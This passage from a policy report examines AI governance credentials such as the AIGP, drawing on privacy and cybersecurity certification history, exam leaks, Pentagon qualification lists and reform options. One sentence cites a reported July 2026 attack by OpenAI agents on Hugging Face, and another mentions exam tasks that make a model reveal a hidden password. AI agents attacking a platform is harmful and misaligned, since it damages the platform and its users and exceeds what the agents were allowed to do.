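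The IAPP also used its existing training team for the AIGP course. The team finished it in 17 weeks, although a certification course usually takes about a year. To save time, the IAPP invited outside experts to its headquarters to record video lessons. Marla Berry, the training director, said members would recognise themes from the privacy management courses. She promised more frequent updates than the usual yearly ones, and the IAPP held back a printed textbook because the field was changing so fast.

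Speed helped employers who needed trained staff, and outside experts reduced the risk that privacy trainers would simply rewrite what they knew. But a familiar course is easier to sell to existing customers, and privacy staff are the obvious buyers. In the CNIL's November 2025 survey, 71% of officers whose organisations used or planned to use AI wanted their role to include checking compliance with the EU AI Act. The role already included this for 55%, but only 27% said they knew the Act well, so at least 28% were responsible for checking compliance with a law they did not know well.

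When asked what they wanted to learn, 55% of French officers chose the Act and how it fits with the GDPR, 47% chose methods for assessing AI risks, and 31% chose a technical understanding of AI. A certifying body that follows its customers' preferences would give law more space than technology. Law is also the easiest part to test with multiple-choice questions, which gives the certifying body a second reason to favor it.

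Many of the officers who most need training can't easily buy it. Two thirds have no budget. Only 7% of those who do the job occasionally, with little time or support, have taken any AI training, compared with 31% of well-resourced specialists. Private credentials and courses probably reach the specialists first, in AI as in privacy.

### Where the comparison with privacy is weak

The GDPR required organisations to appoint a data protection officer, tell the regulator who it was and be able to defend the choice. The AI Act requires no AI officer and does not mention data protection officers. Companies can meet its AI literacy duty with internal training, so the Act gives them much less reason to seek a credential. People who expect the AIGP to grow as the CIPP did after 2016 are assuming a legal incentive that Europe has not created.

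Privacy examiners also had a stable text to work from. Article 39 of the GDPR lists the officer's tasks, and the French regulator could build its 17 required skills around them. One of those skills is identifying the legal basis for using personal data. The GDPR lists the possible bases, so an examiner can describe a case and ask which one applies. No article specifies how much testing a credit model needs before a bank uses it, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

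In 2021 about seven in ten French officers reported little or no difficulty understanding and applying the GDPR's rules. In the 2025 survey, however, 54% of those whose organisations used or planned to use AI called AI's legal framework unclear or still changing, and 62% found it hard to work out which of the AI Act's risk levels applied to a system. This gap may narrow with time, as the GDPR was once new too. But guidance on the law won't teach an officer to judge a model's test results, and 39% said they lacked a technical understanding of AI systems.

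The CIPP also had no competitors at first, while the AIGP faced rivals from ISACA within about a year. A sole early credential can become the standard simply because employers have heard of no other. AI employers have several credentials to choose from, and the security credentials many of their staff already hold have a longer commercial history than the CIPP.

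## What the history of cybersecurity certification shows

Security certification is ten years older than privacy certification, and government has done far more to create demand for it. The US Department of Defense made certain private credentials a condition of work, which no law has yet done for AI governance. Crash courses and leaked exams have damaged some security credentials, showing who notices when a certificate loses much of its meaning.

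### From fifty holders to accreditation

In 1989, several groups of security professionals formed the consortium now called ISC2. They finished their first body of knowledge in 1992 and launched the CISSP in 1994, when nearly 50 people earned it, according to ISC2 (2024). By the end of 2025, ISC2 counted 191,036 CISSP holders.

The CISSP requires candidates to pass an exam and have five years of paid security work, which an existing holder or ISC2 itself must confirm. People who pass the exam without that experience become "associates" until they have it. The AIGP has no equivalent experience requirement.

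ISC2 earned accreditation for the CISSP under ISO/IEC 17024 in June 2004, a year after the standard appeared. It was the first security certifier that ANAB accredited. All nine of its certifications are now accredited, and the next full review is due in 2029 (ISC2, 2024). The CISSP was ten years old when it was accredited, about the same age as the CIPP when the IAPP got its accreditation. The timing was good for ISC2 because the Department of Defense issued Directive 8570 two months later.

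### How one buyer made private exams nearly compulsory

Directive 8570 and the manual that followed in December 2005 required people in the US Defense Department's information security jobs, including contractors, to hold a certification from an approved list. According to Jones in *IAT Level II*, the last publicly available chart, from March 2023, listed seven qualifying exams for mid-level technical staff. No single exam was compulsory, but anyone who wanted one of these jobs had to buy one of the seven.

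A contract clause enforced the rule for contractors. *8140 Certification Requirements on a Cleared IT Contract* quotes the clause, under which anyone without a current certification "shall be denied access to DoD information systems" for security work. Employers could not bill for contractors who could not log in, so they had a direct reason to pay for exams.

In February 2023, the department replaced the 8570 manual with DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023), usually called 8140. The new manual sorts staff by work role and lets them qualify through education, training or certification. Military and civilian staff have nine months to do so, and a year to qualify on the job as well. If they miss either deadline without a waiver, the department must take them off the work.

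A certification reaches the 8140 list in four steps:

1. An accreditor finds that the scheme meets ISO/IEC 17024.
2. Someone nominates the certification to the department's Cyberspace Workforce Management Board for a particular role and level of proficiency.
3. If the board votes to proceed, an independent reviewer compares the certification's content with the core tasks and knowledge of the role. At least 70% has to match.
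4. The board votes on whether to accept it.

The review concerns what an exam covers, and those steps don't measure its difficulty, so a certifying body could lower the pass mark and the exam would still match 70% of the role. Only the accreditation step is likely to detect this.

Matching certifications to cybersecurity roles is laborious. The department retired its AI tool for this in July 2025, and people now do the work. Isnor (2026), the official who runs the programme, reports in the presentation *DoD 8140 Deep Dive* that experts spent eight weeks checking 21 certifications against 11 roles.

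The list also creates business for accreditors. ANAB's *DoD 8140.03* states that the manual requires accreditation by ANAB, but the manual also accepts the NCCA and accreditors that work to ISO/IEC 17011. A certifying body that relied on ANAB's page would not know it could choose another accreditor.

### What the list did to demand

The programme covers about 175,000 military and civilian staff, according to Isnor's June 2026 update of *DoD 8140 Deep Dive*. *SEC536*, a SANS course page, estimates the total at about 225,000 positions when contractors are included. SANS sells training, and its sister organisation, GIAC, sells certifications.

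Certifying bodies compete for places on the list and then advertise them. ISC2 (2024) claims that its certifications cover 85% of 54 approved roles, "more than any other provider", while SANS claims that GIAC has the largest range of approved certifications. Both claims could be true, since one counts roles and the other counts certifications. ISACA also announced when its CISA and CISM certifications joined the list.

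The effect extends to private employers. In ISC2's *2024 Annual Report*, an Air Force official who holds the CISSP says that many private organisations require certifications that 8140 accepts. The comment appears in ISC2's own publicity, but it is plausible, because an employer that might bid for defence work has a reason to hire people who already qualify. No published figures separate the demand that the Pentagon created from the demand that would have existed anyway, such as from banks and hospitals, which also wanted security staff in those years.

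Employers still use the old list, although the rule behind it has ended. Contractors stayed on 8570 after 2023 because the purchasing regulation still referred to it. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have used replacement text that omits the clause on denying access. Yet Jones writes that the old requirement still appears in thousands of contractor job descriptions, although the official chart has been behind a login since 2023 and many applicants cannot look it up.

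The new rules also weaken the certifying bodies' position with military and civilian staff. According to Isnor's March presentation, there are 61 recognised certifications and 214 government-owned training options. One 40-hour government course satisfies the knowledge requirement for a whole group of support roles at every level, according to DoD (2025). Casey Marks of ISC2 said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Shifts Cyber Workforce Strategy to Prioritize Skills Over Pedigree* that the change had been "a little slow going".

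### No list yet for AI roles

The department added 11 data and AI roles to its framework in September 2022, according to DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Management*. They include an AI Risk and Ethics Specialist and an AI Test and Evaluation Specialist. Data and AI roles make up about 8% of the framework's workforce, or roughly 14,000 people if that share applies to the 175,000.

No credential qualifies anyone for the AI roles yet, because the department has not published a list for them. It began collecting possible qualifications in March 2025, but the office responsible for AI still has to validate them (DoD). The department's existing list, dated September 2025 and still current in October 2026, covers only cybersecurity, IT and support roles (*DoD 8140 Certification List*, 2026). People in the AI roles have until 15 February 2028 to qualify.

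An AI credential could also qualify people for ordinary security roles. CompTIA began selling SecAI+, an exam on AI and cybersecurity, in 2026. CompTIA describes the exam's match to 8140 roles as "pending official confirmation", and the current 8140 list is older than the exam. The AIGP cannot join any 8140 list until the IAPP gets it accredited.

The prospect of joining the list already seems to affect certifying bodies. CompTIA obtained ANAB accreditation for SecAI+ in the year the certification went on sale. The company may simply have been well prepared, since it has a dozen other accredited certifications, but a large buyer that insists on accreditation gives every certifying body a reason to seek it early. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) suggests that the demand will grow.

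### Crash courses and the Microsoft engineers

In the late 1990s, employers wanted people who could run networks on Microsoft's software, and the Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer (MCSE) credential became a common way to prove that skill. Candidates had to pass a series of exams, mostly multiple choice, but did not need any work experience. Training companies sold courses of about two weeks that promised to take a beginner through all the exams. Websites known as "braindumps" published questions that earlier candidates had memorised.

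Course sellers profited when candidates passed quickly, and candidates gained a credential that was then worth a large raise. Microsoft earned most of its money from software, so it had a reason to want many certified engineers, each of whom was likely to recommend that software to an employer. It also had a reason to want competent engineers, because customers might blame Windows for a badly run network.

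Employers and colleagues were the first to notice people who had passed every Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer (MCSE) exam but couldn't fix a server, and they began calling them "paper MCSEs". Nobody measured how common they were, and experienced engineers had a reason to exaggerate, since newcomers were competing for their jobs. Still, the complaint spread widely enough to hurt honest holders, whose certificates looked the same as everyone else's.

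Microsoft responded by replacing the exams for its older Windows NT system with harder ones for Windows 2000, and it later added simulations in which candidates had to configure a system. In 2002 a man who had sold Microsoft exam questions and answers online pleaded guilty in a US federal court to stealing trade secrets.

Microsoft was less willing to take certificates away. It had planned to withdraw certification at the end of 2001 from Windows NT engineers who had not passed the new exams, but dropped the plan that October after holders objected. New candidates faced a harder exam, while the engineers whose certificates had drawn complaints kept them, with a label showing which version they had passed.

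### The CREST leak

CREST, a British non-profit, certifies penetration testers, who, with permission, break into clients' systems to find weaknesses. Its exams include practical tasks. A testing company whose staff passed could sell more work, because the British government's CHECK scheme, under which private companies test public systems, accepted the exams as proof of skill.

In August 2020 an anonymous user posted files on the code-sharing site GitHub that included detailed notes on CREST's exams. Some of the files appeared to come from NCC Group, a CREST member and one of Britain's largest testing companies, which acknowledged that some were its internal training material. A CREST inquiry found breaches of exam confidentiality. CREST later rewrote its exams and moved them to commercial test centres.

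Employers had the strongest incentive to learn the exam tasks in advance. A candidate gains from knowing them once, but a company gains every time a new employee passes. Companies can also collect notes over many years, which individuals rarely can. CREST had little reason to look for misconduct among these companies because it depended on them for membership fees, exam candidates and many of the experts who wrote and marked the exams. An outsider exposed the problem, which would have remained unknown to the public if the files had stayed private.

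AI governance credentials could develop a similar weakness if consultancies start sending whole teams to the same exam. The IAPP and ISACA could check for it by comparing results across employers. If a company's staff do unusually well on old questions but no better than others on new ones, the company has probably been collecting the old questions.

### A free exam, then an annual fee

In July 2022 ISC2 pledged to provide one million people with free training and exams for a new entry-level credential, Certified in Cybersecurity (CC) (ISC2's *Building a Defensive Line One Million Strong* (2022)). The offer covered one exam attempt, according to Fortune. Anyone who passed paid a $50 annual fee to become a member. ISC2 closed the programme to newcomers in May 2026 and now charges $199 for the exam.

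| Stage | People | Share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | More than 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Took the course | More than 570,000 | 57% |
| Earned the CC | More than 65,000 | 6.5% |
| Earned a second, more advanced ISC2 credential | Nearly 9,000 | 0.9% |

ISC2's *1 Million People Provided Cybersecurity Training and Exam* describes the goal as enabling a million people to enrol, which is much easier than putting them through an exam. ISC2's annual report says that 570,000 people completed the course, but the closing announcement, ISC2 (2026), says they took it. Neither document reports how many people sat the exam and failed, so the pass rate is unknown.

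The case that the programme widened access rests mainly on the second row. Hundreds of thousands of people in 178 countries studied the basics of security for free, and many will have learned that they didn't want the job, which is also useful. Those who passed gained an accredited credential that the Pentagon accepts. ISC2 also pledged half of the places to under-represented groups. Results on that pledge are harder to find, but women made up only 18% of the 22,053 people who enrolled in the EU (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform).

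The other reading is that ISC2 gave away an exam to recruit people who would pay fees. Its membership grew from 167,396 in 2021 to 262,874 in 2024, when 69,083 people held the CC. The number of CC holders rose by about 24,800 (56%) in 2024, although 35,000 people apparently earned the credential that year, so about 10,000 must have left, close to a quarter of those who held it when the year began. At the end of 2025 the count was 68,991, which means about as many people left that year as joined.

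The fees alone look like a poor return on the free exams. If 23% of CC holders leave each year, the average holder pays about $217 in total, barely more than the price of the exam ISC2 gave away, and ISC2 also paid for the exams of everyone who failed. All current CC holders pay at most $3.4 million a year, about a tenth of ISC2's renewal income.

ISC2 could earn more from further credentials. In a 2024 survey, 54% of CC holders planned to pursue another ISC2 credential within a year. About 14% of those who passed through the programme, or 9,000 people, have earned one. If all of them had bought the CISSP exam at $749, an older price listed in ANSI's *Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) Certification*, ISC2 would have received $6.7 million, but most probably chose something cheaper. ISC2 may have wanted both to widen access and to gain customers, and the figures suggest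 it did better at widening access.

The programme also changed who belongs to ISC2. Members elect the board, and up to a quarter of them now hold the entry-level credential, the CC. CC holders who want a higher credential have more reason than established CISSPs to prefer an easier exam for it.

### Exams that test the work itself

The best-known alternative to multiple-choice exams in security is the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), sold by OffSec. Candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers in OffSec's lab while a supervisor watches remotely. They then have another day to write a report on how they did it, and examiners mark the report.

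| | Multiple choice, such as the CISSP | Practical, such as the OSCP |
|---|---|---|
| What the candidate does | Picks answers at a test centre | Breaks into computers and reports on it |
| Cost of one more candidate | Low, because a computer marks the exam | High, because people watch for a day and read a report |
| Effect of a leak | Small if the question pool is large | Large, because there are few sets of computers |
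| Range of the subject | Wide | Narrow |

Supervision and marking account for much of the difference in cost between practical and multiple-choice exams. Suppose a supervisor who earns $15 an hour watches six candidates at once, and an examiner who earns $60 an hour spends two hours on each report. Supervising and marking a 24-hour practical exam then costs $180 per candidate, while supervising a three-hour multiple-choice exam costs about $8. For 10,000 candidates, the totals are $1.8 million and $75,000.

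Multiple-choice exams are also easier to protect from leaks than practical ones. ISC2's volunteers wrote or improved more than 10,000 questions in 2025, and its main exams now adapt to each candidate, so two people see different questions. If an exam draws 100 questions from a pool of 2,000 and 200 of the pool leak, a cheat would recognise about ten. If a practical exam rotates among five sets of computers and the solution to one leaks, a candidate who has read it has a one-in-five chance of knowing the entire exam. The CREST leak involved practical tasks, so testing real skills does not in itself protect an exam.

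Penetration testers tend to trust the OSCP more than written exams because passing it requires doing a small version of the job. But the lab is much simpler than a company with defenders, and the exam would be a poor test of a security manager, whose work the CISSP covers better. OffSec, which runs the exam, also had a commercial interest, because for years it sold the exam only with its course.

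Examiners can agree on the main result of a practical hacking exam because a candidate either has or has not taken control of a computer. In AI governance, a review of a credit model's risk assessment has no comparably clear result. AI security is closer to hacking, since an exam could ask candidates to make a model reveal a hidden password. But the SecAI+ exam allows 60 minutes for up to 60 questions, which leaves little time for such tasks.

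### Job advertisements and security performance

There is plenty of evidence that employers ask for security credentials, but little that credential holders protect systems better. Yener and colleagues found the CISSP listed even in privacy job postings. ISC2 found that 65% of employed CC holders work in cybersecurity, but that figure is about who gets hired. Employers that use the credential as a filter would produce the same result even if the exam measured nothing.

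In 2013 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether cybersecurity should become a formal profession with common requirements. It concluded that the field was too varied for one answer, and that strict requirements could keep capable people out of occupations that were still changing. This reasoning closely fits AI governance in 2026, but it rests on expert judgement rather than a comparison of the work of certified and uncertified staff.

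Breaches are a poor measure of security staff, as they are of privacy staff, and a single employee seldom causes or prevents one. Companies with large security budgets probably also hire more certified people, whether or not certification helps.

The Pentagon may now have the best data for comparing certification with other routes to qualification. Its 2026 reporting covered 92,000 people and recorded whether each had qualified through education, training or certification. For cybersecurity roles, it also recorded whether they had qualified on the job. Researchers could compare how quickly people on each route qualified on the job, and how often they failed to. They would need to adjust for experience, because people choose their own route. Supervisors who respect the CISSP might also approve its holders sooner, which would bias the comparison.

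Some people in the department already doubt that a certificate is enough. Gawne told GovCIO Media & Research that 8570 "brought us a certification base" when the aim had been to develop talent (*DOW Shifts Cyber Workforce Strategy Toward Skills-Based Model*). A hiring pilot that won an award in 2026 used hands-on assessments instead of relying on résumés (DoW CIO's *DoD 8140 Program*). Like METR, the Pentagon employs people who can judge such tests.

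### A chartered title above the certificates

By the mid-2010s British employers faced many security credentials, from ISC2, ISACA, CREST and others, with no agreed way to compare them. In its 2016 cyber security strategy, the government proposed a body that could bring the profession together and award chartered status, which engineers and accountants already had. After a public consultation in 2018, the government paid an alliance of existing professional bodies to design the new body. The UK Cyber Security Council opened in 2021 and received its Royal Charter the following year.

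The council sets a standard for each specialism and licenses professional bodies to assess people against it. Applicants submit evidence of their work and discuss it with experienced practitioners. A certificate can support an application but isn't enough on its own to earn the title. ISC2 and its competitors can therefore continue to sell exams while the council, which sells no exam of its own, decides what chartered status requires.

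Because of that separation, a licensed body cannot lower the written standard to attract applicants. It can still interpret the standard generously in interviews, much as a marker can with a practical task. The incumbents also helped to build the system, as ISC2 describes itself as a founding member of the council, and the alliance that designed the council included organisations that sell credentials.

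The council cannot certify people on anything like the CISSP's scale, because employers can hire security staff without a chartered title and assessment by interview is slow. Its best source of demand is again the government as a customer. The National Cyber Security Centre has begun to require the council's titles for people who carry out tests under its CHECK scheme.

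## Ways to change the incentives

The UK Cyber Security Council sets the standard for a professional title and leaves other organisations to sell exams. Governments could take a similar approach to AI governance credentials. They could also change who pays for an exam, what a certifying body has to publish, or what happens to a certified person who does bad work. Most of these changes would take money or control from someone who has it now.

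### Taking courses away from the examiner

A law could forbid organisations from selling courses for exams they run. ISO/IEC 17024 allows accredited bodies to do both if they control the conflict of interest. Under a ban, the people who choose what an exam covers could add a task that is hard to coach without losing course sales.

According to its accounts, ISC2 earned $14.9 million from education and events in 2025, after direct costs. If a ban removed all of that income and ISC2 saved nothing on staff, its exam income would have to rise by about 42% to make up the loss. ISC2 could probably adapt, but a body that is losing money on a new exam might have to drop it.

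Separating teaching from examining has little official support in AI. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, suggests that government could require accredited trainers to deliver certification, which would tie the two more closely together.

The main argument against banning certifying bodies from selling courses, drawn from Strausz's work on certifiers, is that a body with less income at risk has less reason to protect its reputation. A ban would also be easy to evade. A certifying body could license its logo and syllabus to training companies for a share of their fees and gain from course sales much as before, so the law would have to cover such deals too.

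### Letting employers pay

The obvious model for changing who pays is the Gujarat experiment, in which a central pool paid auditors whom the plants had not chosen. With exams, the pressure on a certifying body comes from the total number of candidates rather than any single one, so a pool would help only if it paid the body a fixed sum regardless of how many people took or passed the exam.

If an exam costs $1 million a year to maintain, as in the earlier example, a hundred employers could each pay $10,000 into a pool, and candidates would pay only the testing company's charge. The certifying body would then earn nothing extra from a lower pass mark.

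If a pool of employers funded the exam, the certifying body would earn nothing extra from making it better. Each employer would also be tempted to leave the pool, because it could still hire people with the credential without contributing. A compulsory levy would stop employers from leaving, but a government would need more confidence in the exam than anyone can yet justify before taxing employers for it.

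Pooling looks more practical for accreditors. A fund could collect the fees that certifying bodies already pay and assign each body an accreditor at random, for little more than the present cost. Accreditors would then have no need to please large customers, but each certifying body would still set its own pass mark.

### Publishing results

Certifying bodies could publish how many people pass on the first attempt, how many holders needed a retake, and when the pass mark last changed. This would take almost no extra work, because they already have the numbers. The NCCA's standards have called for a yearly summary of certification activity, and France's data protection regulator collects pass rates for its own scheme.

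A single pass rate can mislead because it depends on who takes the exam as well as how hard the exam is. Suppose 90% of experienced candidates pass and 40% of newcomers do. The overall rate is 80% if four fifths of the candidates are experienced, and 50% if one fifth are. A body that wanted to look strict could lower its pass rate by advertising to beginners. Publishing separate rates for people with different amounts of experience would remove most of this problem.

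The harder problem is that candidates can read the figures too. Those who want the easiest exam have more reason to check them than a busy hiring manager does. Publishing the figures could send weak candidates to the lenient bodies faster than it sends employers to the strict ones.

Outcome studies that compare people who passed with people who failed are less open to that objection, because a body cannot improve its result by attracting different candidates. The design described earlier, with 140 reviewers and ten files each, would cost about $210,000 in pay if each file took two hours at $75 an hour. That is about 5% of the IAPP's 2024 surplus before investment gains. The study would use less than 2% of DSIT's £11 million fund for new ways of assuring AI systems, though ministers would have to widen the fund's purpose.

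### Testing the work

A practical task would move some of the judgement from the question writers to the markers. If marking cost $300 per candidate, as guessed earlier, the task would raise the AIGP's non-member price of $799 by more than a third. A body could cut the average cost by giving the task only to people who had passed the written exam. If 70% passed, marking would cost $210 for each person who took the written exam.

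Employers have some reason to want this. DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute on the skills AI auditors need, and found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

A portfolio of past work is cheaper for the examiner than a live task, but newcomers have none to submit. A reviewer's best work usually consists of confidential documents about an employer's systems, and DSIT reports that companies hesitate to share such information even with their own auditors. Language models can also write a convincing risk assessment, so the examiner would have to question candidates in person to learn whether the reasoning was their own.

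Live tasks avoid most of these problems but let markers be generous, and evidence from other markets suggests they would be. Double marking helps but takes more hours. Groves and colleagues add that requiring real experience would keep some people out, while a broad and simple scheme would give employers less information.

### Small credentials that expire quickly

The same study recommends certification in modular tracks. One interviewee suggested tracks for technical testing, running a risk management process and evaluating legal questions. Another wanted layered certification, with different requirements for newcomers and experienced staff. The study uses privacy certification as its model, where someone can start with the CIPP and then add a healthcare credential. It recommends that governments either create such certifications or accredit the organisations that offer them.

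Separate tracks would let a certifying body set how long each credential lasts by how quickly its subject changes. If a fifth of what a legal exam covers goes out of date each year, only about half of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%) is still correct after three years. A one-year term for that track would keep at least about 80% correct, while a track on basic statistics could safely run for five years.

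Each track needs its own questions and pass-mark study. At the earlier break-even point of 2,000 candidates a year per track, five tracks would need 10,000 sittings a year. Small tracks would also produce less of the test data that accreditation requires.

The main danger is commercial, because a body that depends on renewal fees would want to sell short terms and many modules. A holder who needed five tracks, each with its own fee, could pay far more than now for roughly the same assurance. Such a scheme would need a limit on total renewal fees, perhaps tied to the cost of keeping the questions current. Groves and colleagues also want countries to recognise one another's certifications, so that people do not have to buy a new one for each market.

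### A public body above the certifying bodies

The study's interviewees wanted a state-backed body to judge which certifications are good. Certifying bodies would keep their exams and fees but would no longer have the final say on which certifications count. Groves and colleagues say any scheme will need a way to punish malpractice, whoever runs it. Two interviewees wanted regulators to do this, and to punish firms as well as individuals, along with people who no longer have the qualities that earned them the credential.

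In British health care, the Professional Standards Authority plays roughly this role. It oversees the regulators of health professions and accredits registers of practitioners. *Standards for Regulators and Accredited Registers* (2026) applies one set of standards to both. An AI equivalent could accredit registers run by the IAPP, ISACA and others without writing an exam itself.

In 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) concluded from other sectors that a system should be able to remove certifying bodies that perform badly, because a "race to the bottom" damages trust in the good ones too. CDEI also warned against an entry bar so high that it excludes new certifying bodies, which might have better methods.

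The strongest argument against a public arbiter follows from that warning. Most people who know enough to staff it work for organisations that want its approval, and established organisations can best afford its requirements. One interviewee described a similar problem with the EU's Digital Services Act, saying its audit rules were so demanding that most of the work went to the four biggest accounting and consulting firms.

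### What Britain has chosen so far

DSIT's roadmap, published in September 2025, compared three ways government could raise the quality of AI assurance. It could support certification or registration of individuals, certify particular processes such as bias audits, or rely on accreditation of firms. DSIT preferred the first for the near term. It judged the market not yet mature enough for the other two, because there are few technical standards behind them and those are new. It also noted that firms seeking certification of security products under the Common Criteria, an older international scheme, typically waited six months to a year.

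DSIT distinguishes registration, in which a regulated authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience, from certification, which it treats partly as a way to learn. It reported that no existing AI assurance certification came from an issuer accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditor. That finding doesn't cover other accreditors, such as ANAB, which has accredited TRECCERT's credentials. DSIT still thought that creating a regulated body and a professional standard straight away "may be premature".

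In June 2026 the government set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do the groundwork. It has an initial term of one year and a core group of eight:

- BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which leads it
- UKAS
- the British Standards Institution (BSI)
- the National Physical Laboratory
- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute
- Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall, as independent experts

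The first-year products include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for auditors' access to information. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code, and leaves the choice between certification and registration to later work. techUK, the trade association that runs the industry advisory group, describes the same products in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) as the foundations of a certification scheme, probably starting with AI auditors.

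So Britain favours assessing people over accrediting firms, but has not decided how to do it. As of early December 2026, the consortium does not appear to have published its code or skills framework. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still describing its job as helping to build foundations (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

Several members of the consortium would gain from the result. BCS sells memberships and a certificate in the ethical building of AI, and it has called for the registration of AI assurance professionals. BSI sells an algorithm auditing service, and UKAS charges for accreditation. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that the head of BCS looked forward to "world-class registrations and certifications" at the launch. These organisations are also among the few in Britain that know how to run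 such schemes, so excluding them would have meant losing that expertise. A more useful safeguard would be for an organisation without a credential to sell, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, to lead the work on registration.

Removal from a voluntary register is also a penalty only if clients care whether a provider is on it. Britain's Financial Reporting Council has opened applications for a voluntary register of firms and practitioners who check companies' sustainability reports, and will launch it in March 2027, according to Business Quarter's *FRC opens sustainability assurance provider register* (2026). If companies ignore that register when they choose a provider, they would probably ignore an AI register too.

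### A licence with liability

In September 2026, California's governor signed a bill regulating AI auditors. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), after 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts the kinds of AI audit the law covers must be registered with a state agency. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

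This is a licence in the sense that the work is illegal without it, but the summary includes no exam or credential requirement. An auditor has to supply information, pay a fee and stay independent. The independence rule became looser as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking such a job during the audit, and from auditing when they have an interest that would impair their objectivity.

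The other law sets up a voluntary scheme for firms. According to Senator McNerney's office, from 1 January 2027 the same agency will set requirements, including expertise, for independent organisations that assess AI systems. California has therefore chosen to recognise firms and register auditors, but it has not decided which exam, if any, an individual should pass.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered the full cost, each auditor would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year with 500 registered, or $1,000 to $2,000 with 5,000.

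Professional bodies have proposed stricter rules than California's. According to Business Biscuit, a BCS paper recommends that every technologist in a high-stakes AI role be a registered professional who meets independent ethical standards. Logan compared the work to medicine and law, and pointed to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither proposal specifies what an exam for such roles would contain.

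Making reviewers liable for incidents could do more to encourage careful work than the exam does. In the earlier example with invented figures, a careful reviewer prevents about one visible incident every five years. If each incident costs $500,000, that saves about $100,000 a year on average. A reviewer who had to cover the cost of those incidents would have a strong reason to be careful, whatever certificate they held.

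Few individuals could pay such sums, so an employer or an insurer would pay instead. That could be an advantage, because insurers are the only group in this market that would make money from an exam's predictive validity. An insurer would want to know whether people who passed a given exam cause fewer claims, and it would have the records to find out. techUK says insurers already consider assurance practices when they decide on cover.

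There are serious objections to licensing. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that full licensing cut employment in an occupation by 29% on average. If that average applied to the roughly 12,500 people in British AI assurance, there would be about 3,600 fewer of them, in a field where firms already struggle to hire. A licence limited to the most dangerous systems would affect far fewer people, but the person who signs off on such a system may have little power over the company's decisions and could be blamed for them.

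Relying on accountants would partly make up for the missing exam. California exempts licensed accountants from some of its new reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because their own board already disciplines them. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that the profession's existing assurance standards can apply to AI, but leaves open whether they are enough. Its members would gain from that view, but they also already answer to a disciplinary system, unlike most holders of a new AI credential.

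### Whether to wait

Some people think nobody should promote an AI governance credential yet. A syllabus written now would test people on knowledge that may soon be outdated, as some of what the first AIGP holders learned already is. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees wanted a standard general enough to survive such changes but precise enough to be meaningful, which is hard to write. Requiring a credential this early would also shut out able people who learned by doing the work.

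Official bodies have shared part of this worry. In 2023 CDEI doubted that voluntary schemes were developed enough to show who deserved trust, because many of the standards behind them were unfinished. In 2025 DSIT was cautious about a regulated body for similar reasons.

The argument against waiting is that the AIGP is already on sale, and the CIPP's history shows that an early credential can become the default. Four in five BCS members want recognised ethics training or certification, according to Logan, and they will buy what exists. Groves and colleagues fear capture if no trusted body steps in. CDEI observed that scandals had forced reform in sustainability certification, and urged government to act before AI had similar scandals.

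Separating the measures by how easily a government could undo them resolves much of this dispute. A government can at any time stop publishing pass rates, paying for an outcome study or asking for accreditation in contracts, and all three measures produce information that would improve a later decision. A licence or a protected title is much harder to withdraw, because the people who hold it will defend it. Even a list can outlive its purpose. For example, contractors' job advertisements still cite the Pentagon's old one. On present evidence the reversible measures should start now, because the argument for waiting is strong only for rules that bar people from work.

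### A hospital hires its first AI governance lead

A hypothetical British hospital uses thirty AI tools and has nobody in charge of them. One is the patient-ranking system from the earlier exam question, whose vendor will not disclose its tests on older people. The hospital wants someone who would notice this and insist on an answer.

Almost none of the reforms will help this year. The consortium's register does not exist, the British government's list of products has no healthcare track for AI governance, and California's rules apply only within the state. The rules for healthcare AI may also change soon, so an exam on today's rules could quickly become outdated. In September, PSA (2026) welcomed a National AI Commission report on regulating healthcare AI.

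The hospital should not make a credential compulsory, since that would exclude experienced applicants who never earned one. It can run a practical test instead. If it has no AI expert on staff, it could borrow an assessor from another hospital to work with its own statistician. Each of four finalists would spend half a day reviewing two files from invented vendors, one with a serious gap and one without. Including a file without a serious gap would help the assessors identify finalists who object to everything. Paying the finalists £40 an hour and the two assessors £500 each would cost about £1,640.

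If two finalists do equally well, the hospital could reasonably use a credential to decide between them. It might also pay for one after hiring, to give the new lead a structured grounding in law and standards. Before doing either, it could ask the certifying body these questions.

| Question | What the answer tells the hospital |
|---|---|
| Which accreditor has assessed this particular scheme, and when? | Whether anyone outside the seller has checked it |
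| What share of first-time candidates passed last year, by years of experience? | How hard the exam is for people like the applicant |
| How did your experts describe the just-competent candidate, and has the description changed? | Where the pass mark really comes from |
| How many questions ask candidates to find a fault in test results, and how many concern health care? | Whether the exam resembles the job |
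| Can a holder authorise you to tell us how many attempts they needed? | Whether the pass came at the first try |
| Who can overrule the people who set the pass mark, and do they also answer for course sales? | How exposed the standard is to the budget |
| What must existing holders do when the rules change? | Whether an older certificate is still current |
| How many credentials have you withdrawn for poor work, as opposed to unpaid fees? | Whether bad work has consequences |
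| Have you compared scores with performance at work, including people who failed? | Whether the exam predicts anything the hospital cares about |

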